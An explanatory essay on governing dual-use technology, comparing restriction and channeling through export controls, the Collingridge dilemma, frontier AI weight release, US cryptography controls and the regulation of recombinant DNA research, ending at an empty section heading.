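# Restricting or channeling dual-use technology: historical regimes and their lessons for frontier AI

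## What is the difference between restricting a technology and channeling it?

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Enriched uranium can go into a power station or a bomb, and the encryption that protects a bank transfer can also hide a criminal's messages. Governments have broadly responded to such technologies by restricting or channeling them. Restricting means trying to keep people from developing, spreading or using a technology, through a ban, a moratorium or a denial of access. Channeling means letting the technology develop while using rules, vetting and incentives to direct it toward beneficial uses. Both approaches have a long record in cryptography, biology, medicine, and nuclear and chemical technology, and governments now face the same choice over general-purpose artificial intelligence.

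The term "dual use" comes from export control, the rules that require government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign persons. Legal definitions still reflect that origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the US export regulations, describes a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. In everyday use, the term covers anything that can do good or harm. This wider sense suits AI better because a military definition misses harms such as a gang using an AI model to extort money from a hospital.

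The wide sense is also vague, because a determined person can misuse almost anything. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) distinguishes three views of where the danger lies. Determinists look for it in the properties of the thing, intentionalists in the purpose of the person who holds it, and social contextualists in the setting where it is used. A regulator who sees the danger in the thing can draw up a list of things to control, while one who sees it in the purpose has to find out who is asking and why. European Union law does both. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, exporters need permission for every item on an official list, and also for unlisted dual-use items if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

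### The range of instruments

Between outright prohibition and active encouragement lie several instruments, here from the most restrictive to the least.

- A permanent ban. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.
- A moratorium, which stops work for a time. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until scientists had weighed the risks.
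- Export denial. Until January 2026 the United States handled applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under a "presumption of denial", which made refusal the default answer.
- A case-by-case licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with an individual review of each application.
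- Prescription or vetted access. A pharmacist may hand morphine to a patient with a doctor's prescription, and to nobody who simply asks for it.
- General permission with liability. A manufacturer can sell a power saw without a licence for each sale, and pays damages if a defect injures the buyer.
- Subsidy for protective uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders against cyberattack an advantage in access to AI, includes financial incentives for firms that build AI defences for critical infrastructure.

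Bans, moratoria and export denials restrict a technology, while prescriptions, liability and subsidies channel it. A licence can do either, depending on how officials administer it. It amounts to a ban if they refuse nearly every application, and is little more than a register if they approve nearly every one.

Most regimes combine several of these instruments, sometimes for a single product. The January 2026 chip rule, for example, opened individual review only to chips shipped from the United States, on conditions that included independent laboratory testing there before export. The same chips sent to China from a third country stayed under the presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). European law similarly gives general permission for certain exports to friendly countries such as Japan and Canada, requires licences for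 other sales (some of them limited to one named end-user), and lets member states prohibit the transit of goods whose intended use would breach the rules.

Officials are therefore choosing an instrument for a particular use, user and stage of development. A US rule of November 2026 makes fine distinctions between users and between uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries now need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even though the chips never go there. Two identical chips in neighbouring buildings can fall under different rules because of who owns one of them or who rents time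 on the other.

Access can also vary with the stage of development. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a developer whose AI system can find complex flaws in software. The developer first gives it to vetted security researchers and the maintainers of widely used open-source code, so that they can find weaknesses before the wider release. For the most dangerous capabilities, the same proposal would deny access by default, but organisations could still benefit from the system if its operator ran simulated attacks for those that want to test their defences.

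AI does not have to fall under a single regime. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, Vermeer (2024) matches different kinds of AI to different precedents. AI that poses grave risks and depends on large, visible physical resources may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. Low-risk AI may suit light governance like the Internet's. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the encryption model.

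### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing that it does or will do harm, and being able to change it to avoid that harm. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify controls. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

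Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. He attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around the first one and come to depend on it, so that changing one means changing many. People with money or jobs at stake also create political resistance.

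Restricting and channeling are both difficult when a technology's benefits and harms are hard to foresee. An early ban may prevent the benefits as well as the harms. Channeling lets the technology spread, and by the time regulators learn which uses to block, those uses may be too widespread or too heavily relied on to stop.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, because mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo, and keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much of it to buy. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have estimated the cost of equipment to monitor it. Croy thinks prediction improves gradually. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were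 far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy concludes that a sensible policy keeps some correctable options available without requiring every option to be correctable.

The historical record is also evidence against the strongest version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s. They succeeded where a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, and where engineers could build precautions into a small number of facilities, as in nuclear power. They did worse with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". That last phrase fairly describes general-purpose AI, so the article's favorable findings apply to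 AI only partly.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". A government can therefore accept his argument and still not know whether it is too early or too late to regulate AI.

### Frontier models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce one by training, a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

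Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. A supervisor can therefore monitor training much more easily than it can track copies of the trained model.

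How much control remains after training depends on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can record those requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its users gain privacy, independence from the supplier and freedom to modify it, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. Older dual-use rules do little to address this. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, and the EU's dual-use regulation both exclude software that is generally available to the public.

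Hosted access also lets the developer run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as potentially harmful. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the classifier out. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a basic difficulty with classifiers even on the developer's servers, which is that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A question about how a piece of malware spreads might come from a hospital's security staff or from the people attacking the hospital. Decisions based only on the question will block some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. Wybitul proposes reserving such answers for users whose identity the provider has verified. This is a form of trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the general public does not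 get.

Published model weights change the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Cars became hard to control because society came to depend on them. A society can reduce such a dependence at great expense, but it cannot collect every copy of a file. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, rates how reversible each way of losing that option would be. He rates social dependence on AI "difficult" to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible". The ranking rests on how easily people copy software, so one can accept it while doubting that such a model is near. It also answers part of Croy's objection, because one can see without forecasting harms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one. Judging whether that flexibility is worth preserving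 still requires a forecast.

Barnett adds that governments need largely the same capabilities to steer or slow AI development as to stop it, above all the ability to monitor training, which narrows the gap between the two approaches. The exception is a regime that relies mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports, which can do without comprehensive monitoring but provides less assurance.

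### Four measures of success

Drug prescriptions and nuclear inspections seem to have little in common, so comparing them requires measures that apply to both. The four most important are how much harm the regime prevented, how much benefit it prevented, how long it lasted, and what would probably have happened without it.

Prevented harm is hard to count because an attack that never happened leaves no record. It is even harder to count when disasters are rare. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that most people, and even most institutions that run hazardous systems, will never experience a severe failure, so a few decades without one are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century.

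Lost benefit is easy to overlook, because those who bear it seldom know what they missed. The same article gives figures that show how large it can be. Respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed about 35 people at the time, with roughly 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. Where a restriction on nuclear power leads a country to burn more coal, the deaths from coal belong in the account of the restriction. (The comparison covers reactor accidents only and leaves out the spread of nuclear weapons.)

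How long a regime lasted doesn't by itself show whether it worked. A regime that delayed a dangerous capability for ten years and then collapsed may have succeeded, if others used the time to build defences. But a regime failed if everyone worked around it, even if it remained formally in force for decades.

The remaining measure is what would have happened without the regime. It affects how to read all the others, and the evidence on it is mixed. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that these bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of English technology, and takes this as evidence that technologies offering large economic gains are hard to hold back. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to many promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned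 or never built, although many at the time thought they were inevitable. What people thought inevitable at the time is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened. Better evidence comes from how the same technology developed in countries and uses that the regime did not reach.

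## Why did US export controls on cryptography give way?

For about fifty years the United States used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. The controls covered what American companies and researchers sent abroad. They could not stop foreigners from developing their own encryption, and no US law restricted using encryption at home. In the 1990s the government also tried to steer users toward encryption that officials could decrypt when the law allowed it. It had largely abandoned both efforts by January 2000.

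### Keys and key length

Encryption makes a message unreadable using a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to recover the message. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can only try every possible key. Keys are measured in bits, each a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, about 3.1 × 10²⁶ times as many.

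Encryption with a 40-bit key allows about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had requested, describes two successful attacks on it. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second and could have tried them all in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁵ years.

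### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War almost all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments, and the United States put all of it on the Munitions List, its list of military goods. An exporter needed a State Department licence for a specific product and customer. The department could take as long as it liked, refuse on very general grounds, and ignore whether the customer could buy an equivalent elsewhere. No court could review its decision. The rules for goods on the Commerce Department's dual-use list were much more lenient, with a 120-day deadline, judicial review and a legal duty to consider foreign supply.

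The National Research Council identified two purposes behind the controls. The first was to delay the worldwide use of strong encryption, which interferes with intercepting foreign communications. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their access to these communications would shrink in the long run. The second was to let the government watch and influence commercial development, since any company that wanted to export had to show officials how its product worked.

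Civilian cryptography grew quickly in the 1970s. The government adopted a 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret key over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, first tried to restrain the research. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, but the talk went ahead after the university consulted its lawyers, as the National Research Council recounts. The agency also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors submit papers voluntarily, according to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography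 and took sides in the later disputes, and both he and Landau worked for a computer company, so their account is largely from industry's side.

Officials could not control research, so they concentrated on products. To separate military encryption from civilian, they used strength as the test, allowing exports of weaker systems and restricting stronger ones. Diffie and Landau explain that this worked badly because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message, and the equipment looks the same in a general's office as in a banker's.

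Exemptions for particular users and uses worked better for a time. Banks and American firms' foreign subsidiaries could get strong encryption, and products that only verified a user's identity faced lighter rules. The bank exemption made sense while banks were the main customers, but online commerce would soon give shops and shoppers the same need. The exemptions also left out some users who already needed encryption. The National Research Council heard of a break-in at a multinational's support office in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but export rules had hampered this because a Chinese company owned the site.

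In 1992, the NSA and industry reached a compromise on mass-market software. Products could move to the Commerce list if they used one of two approved algorithms with 40-bit keys. Public keys used to set up a connection were limited to 512 bits, since they have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political bargain. Even encryption this weak would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to keep and could not break a key in that time.

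The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and making a stronger version for the domestic market cost money and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Some removed more than the law required. One told the committee that it had removed all the cryptography from a product, including identity checks that the rules exempted.

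### PGP, the Clipper chip and key escrow

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread over the internet after its release in 1991. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. In the meantime, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government didn't challenge the book. It held, and later wrote into its regulations, that a printed program could be exported freely but the same program on a disk needed a licence.

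The Clinton administration's alternative was key escrow, in which the user gets strong encryption and a third party keeps a copy of the key that officials can obtain with legal authority. In 1993 the government proposed such a standard, known as Clipper after its chip, with 80-bit keys that it would split between federal agencies. Clipper was an attempt at channeling because it offered better protection than the 56-bit standard to anyone who accepted government access. The government adopted the standard, but few people bought devices that used it.

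Officials then tried to use export permission as an incentive to adopt key escrow. In 1995 they offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were in escrow. The following year President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed a company to export 56-bit products without escrow for two years if it committed to building or marketing "key recovery" products, a new name for much the same idea as escrow. The company had to submit a business plan and meet its milestones to renew the permission every six months.

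The transfer was less of a concession than it looked, because most of the staff who handled encryption licences moved from one department to the other. The rule also removed one of the main advantages of the Commerce list, the usual duty to consider foreign supply. The president determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and exempted encryption from that duty.

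Key escrow failed largely because users had little to gain from it. A business might want a spare copy in case it lost a key, but it could make one without involving the government. Official escrow added the risk that someone would break into the store of keys. Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept it. A 1998 advisory report to the Commerce Department, reproduced in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), said that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that every American product had a back door. Criminals could ignore the scheme. The National Research Council noted that even a law against unescrowed encryption would be easy to evade, because a user could encrypt a message privately before putting it through the approved device.

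The administration's public argument for escrow also lost it support inside government. The argument rested on the needs of the police, who want to read a named suspect's messages under a court order, whereas intelligence agencies want to search foreign traffic in bulk and in secret. Diffie and Landau think the agencies lost interest in defending the proposals as they moved toward what the police needed. In September 1998 the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products, though by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. It also began "retreating from earlier key recovery requirements", as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* puts it.

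### *Bernstein v. United States*

The controls also faced a constitutional challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a short program that showed how to build an encryption system around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output that nobody can reverse. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction made no sense. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. It replied that he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued.

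Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost never allows, because they required official permission before publication. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Under the rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. A case referred to the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

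The government replied that it controlled source code because of its function, not its ideas. Judge Nelson, dissenting, largely agreed. He reasoned that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something and could not read the code, so exporting it was closer to supplying a tool than to speaking. The majority answered that text does not lose First Amendment protection because it has a practical function. Its ruling was narrow, however. It gave no opinion on whether the First Amendment covers object code, the version that a computer runs, and it objected to the unlimited discretion and lack of safeguards in this particular licensing scheme. A licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and court review might have survived.

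The ruling never became a lasting precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government issued new regulations first, and the rehearing never took place. Diffie and Landau report that the government was relieved, because it feared the Supreme Court would strike down the controls.

The challenged rules treated showing software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and this feature has outlasted the dispute. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied a similar principle to two AI models in June 2026.

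### The January 2000 rules

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) stopped using key length as the main test. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after submitting the product for technical review, and could ship if they heard nothing within 30 days. Widely sold "retail" products could go to governments as well. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after emailing the bureau the web address. Other sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, some exporters had to report their sales, and the embargoes on seven countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place.

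These rules separated civilian from military use according to who the customer was and how the product was sold. Diffie and Landau call them "a clever compromise" because a small company could buy what it liked, while equipment for protecting national communications networks, the main target of American interception, stayed under closer control.

Several pressures had built up by then. A bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction in 1999, and the administration changed the rules itself before the House could vote. Vice President Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software to save money, and that software would have good encryption only if its makers could sell it worldwide. The controls also assumed that software had an identifiable manufacturer,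 and open-source development undermined that assumption because volunteers abroad could add encryption to any program exported without it.

Allied governments were also withdrawing their support for the controls. In 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt only mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Then a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that it was used to spy for commercial advantage. This gave European governments their own reason to want strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption traded among its members and with close partners, and within months the United States eased its rules for the same countries.

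### Did the controls work?

The best-known evidence that the controls had become futile is a survey that Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published in June 1999. They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. Their example of a commercial loss was Brokat, a German firm that began by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so the controls had also cost American firms sales of other software.

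Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of its five authors worked for a security software company. The larger weakness is that the survey counted products, not users. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer, and some foreign products may have been less secure than advertised. A specialist could easily buy strong encryption abroad, but an office worker using an American word processor or browser still got only what the export rules allowed.

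That difference supports the case for the controls. Encryption protects most people only when it is built into the products they already use, and American companies made most of those products. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography worldwide, even though they could not reach major powers, which relied on their own systems. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The delay in the spread of encryption left a great deal of traffic readable, so an intelligence agency could value it highly even while its most careful targets used unbreakable codes.

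The controls probably delayed encryption by default by some years, but nobody has a reliable figure. The Council noted that few people used encryption even inside the United States, where it was legal, and that many did not think about security. That comparison is imperfect because export rules had weakened domestic products too. The years after 2000 offer a better one. In 2005 Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "minuscule", and most web pages still loaded without encryption until the middle of the 2010s. Cost and indifference evidently caused much of the delay that both sides had attributed to the controls.

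The Council weighed this intelligence benefit against the harm to businesses and individuals whose data was exposed to thieves and foreign spies. Thirteen of its sixteen members had access to classified information, and the Council still concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government relax the controls progressively without abolishing them. It expected the policy to fail eventually, mainly because export controls can hold back products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". It thought the controls had worked reasonably well for hardware, which has to cross borders physically. Vermeer makes the same point about technology in general, that physical assets are much easier to govern than information.

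### Export-grade encryption after the controls

Weak encryption remained in use after the rules that had required it ended. Web servers had supported export-grade connections so that foreign browsers could reach them, and many operators never switched the option off. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit public key, the old export maximum. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted it. The attacker could then work out the private key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and read or change the traffic between the browser and the website. A University of Michigan scan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the attack became public.

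A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It forced a different method of agreeing on keys down to 512 bits, this time through a flaw in the security protocol itself. David Adrian and colleagues reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

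These figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how many thefts resulted. But the policy had left American websites and their American visitors among those at risk fifteen years after the government dropped the 512-bit limit. The restriction itself had become entrenched in Collingridge's sense, because officials could repeal the rule in a day but could not remove the code that companies had written to comply with it.

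### What remains today

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. Most products leave the United States under a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence if certain conditions are met. The main one, License Exception ENC, descends from the January 2000 rules. Depending on the product, the exporter either classifies it and reports it once a year, or submits it to the government and waits 30 days. Makers of more sensitive items, such as equipment for large networks, also report their sales twice a year and need licences for some government customers. In 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring email notice for published source code that uses standard cryptography. Most companies now have only paperwork to complete, from which the government still learns who makes which products.

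### The controls on intrusion software

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added new software controls in December 2013, this time aimed at hacking tools. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold governments tools for breaking into phones and computers, and some of those governments had used them against dissidents and journalists. The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract data or to make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so that people would not become exporters by carrying infected laptops abroad.

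Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher commonly writes an exploit, code that makes the vulnerable program run instructions supplied from outside. Explaining the exploit to the software's maker in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. People trying to fix a flaw need the same information as those trying to use it, and they often need it within hours.

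The European Union put the entries into force at the end of 2014. The United States proposed its own version in May 2015, with a licence requirement for every country except Canada and a presumption of denial for tools that used previously unknown flaws. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. Researchers would have demonstrated new flaws there so that vendors could repair them. The Commerce Department shelved its proposal, and the US government returned to the other members to renegotiate the text, with security researchers on its delegation.

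The December 2017 amendments removed technology used for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls. The software entry still covered tools for generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software, but it now excluded ordinary updates that a system's owner or operator had authorised. The United States finally adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule, which created a licence exception for most defensive exports but not for those to many government buyers in countries of concern.

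## How did biology come to permit genetic engineering but restrict some pathogen research?

While American cryptographers were resisting government controls in the 1970s, American biologists were asking for controls on their own work. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an engineered microbe might start an epidemic. The technique is now routine in laboratories and drug factories, but governments still ban biological weapons and restrict some experiments on viruses that could cause a pandemic.

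Recombinant DNA depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA with matching ends. A researcher can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Bacteria with the human insulin gene can make insulin for people with diabetes. But the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape and make people ill.

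### The voluntary pause and the Asilomar conference

The dispute began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a younger colleague, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Two years later, Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids and put the result into bacteria. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work.

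In a July 1974 letter, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Boyer and Cohen were not on the committee but signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, although they had as much to gain from the technique as anyone. Vermeer, relying on Berg's recollection, reports that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause.

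The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, about 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether and how to resume the research. Berg chose whom to invite. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the research they were going to do.

On the last morning they agreed that work should go ahead with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. Another was Cohen, who refused to support wording he had not seen. The next day a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim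 rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

The scientists at Asilomar could not measure the risks, so they agreed to rank experiments by estimated danger, require stronger containment for the more dangerous ones, and start with strict rules that they would relax as evidence came in. Physical containment meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory. The lowest level required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, filtered air and showers on the way out. Biological containment meant working with bacteria and viruses that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment at the conference because it would still work if someone made a mistake. Given the containment then available, the participants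 also ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

In June 1976, the NIH turned these principles into detailed Guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Researchers also had to answer to a biosafety committee at their own institution, and these committees took over more of the supervision as the rules loosened.

Johnson (1982), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes how the NIH relaxed its rules in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. By 1978, officials had concluded that the original rules were stricter than necessary. Participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had also dismissed the fear that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, would turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Revised Guidelines took effect around the start of 1979. They required the NIH to publish each proposed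 change and the advisory committee to discuss it in public. In January 1980, the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of all studies used, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981, it exempted K-12 research altogether.

In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In October 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, the first drug of its kind. Until then, patients had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

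The regime therefore let a valuable technology proceed quickly, but it is weaker evidence that such regimes can prevent harm. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of 1975 appear to have been greatly overstated. If K-12 was never going to cause an epidemic, containing it prevented very little. Meanwhile, the seven-month pause and about four years of strict rules slowed some researchers and forced others to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. Fredrickson objects to judging the conference by what scientists learned later. He is right that the decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time, but that doesn't show how much danger it averted.

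The NIH reversed most of the Guidelines' restrictions within six years, which shows that a regulator can correct itself. This fits Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to reverse.

### Why scientists complied

The NIH enforced the Guidelines, which were never law, through its grants, and an institution that broke them risked losing its federal money. Other federal agencies that funded recombinant DNA research adopted the same rules. University biologists depended heavily on these grants, so few could ignore the conditions. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives professional duty as a further reason for compliance, and notes that scientists accustomed to freedom of research found guidelines more acceptable than legislation. Guidelines were also easier to revise, which mattered in a field that was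 changing quickly.

Accounts differ on why companies complied. Johnson says most did so voluntarily, whereas the National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their powers to compel the few private laboratories then in the field. Companies that hoped to sell drugs would need FDA approval anyway, so they had a reason to cooperate even where nobody forced them.

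The scientists also feared legal liability and government control. On the last evening at Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained their possible liability for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to agree on rules of their own. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, but could not agree on any of them.

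Voluntary restraint has since failed in human embryo editing. After scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, many called for a halt to making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it. He attributes the difference from 1974 partly to a lack of consensus, because the later dispute concerned ethics as well as safety. The 1974 pause also required less of scientists, since everyone expected it to end.

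### Cambridge and the local rules

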